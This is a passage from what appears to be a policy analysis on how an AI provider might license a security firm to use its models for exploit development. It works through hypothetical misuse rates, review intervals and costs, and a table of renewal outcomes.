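Suppose the provider approves the 40-person firm for exploit development from 1 July. The grant covers one account organisation, as Anthropic's approvals already do, so a team working in a second one would have to apply separately. It lists the permitted models, allows only tests that clients have authorised, and requires a job number in every session.

Suppose 2 per cent of new holders start misusing their access each year, compared with 0.5 per cent of those who have passed a review. Each review has a 50 per cent chance of finding any misuse under way and costs $5,000, including the expected cost of interruptions. If misuse still does $1 million of harm a year, the formula gives a first term of 4.9 months and later terms of 9.8 months. Rounding these up to six months and a year makes planning easier and raises the expected yearly cost by about 2 per cent.

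The first term ends on 31 December, and the firm applies for renewal by 1 November. A seven-week review would finish on 20 December. By then the reviewer has checked the client's permission for every target in the records and read a random sample of sessions saved each month. Just before the new term starts, the reviewer looks at any flags raised since November. If the provider's review is late, the firm drops to defensive work and gets a partial refund.

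| What the reviewer finds | What happens to the grant |
|---|---|
| Every target has a matching permission | Renewal for a year |
| Three testers have left the firm | Renewal for a year, without their accounts |
| No exploit work for 90 days | Renewal for a year, with exploit development paused until a new contract arrives |
| One client's permission is missing and the firm is still looking for it | Renewal for six months, on condition that the firm finds it or explains the job |
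| A tester attacked a target without permission, and the managers didn't know | Immediate suspension of the tester, and only defensive work for the firm until it explains how this happened |
| The managers knew about the attack | Immediate revocation, with no grace period |

The provider should replace the invented figures as it gains experience. It can work out what a review costs from timesheets, and estimate roughly how often reviewers catch misuse by staging some. If a few hundred reviews find departed testers and idle accounts but no misuse that the monitor missed, the provider could check registers and staff lists every few months at little cost, and read sessions only when it has a specific reason.
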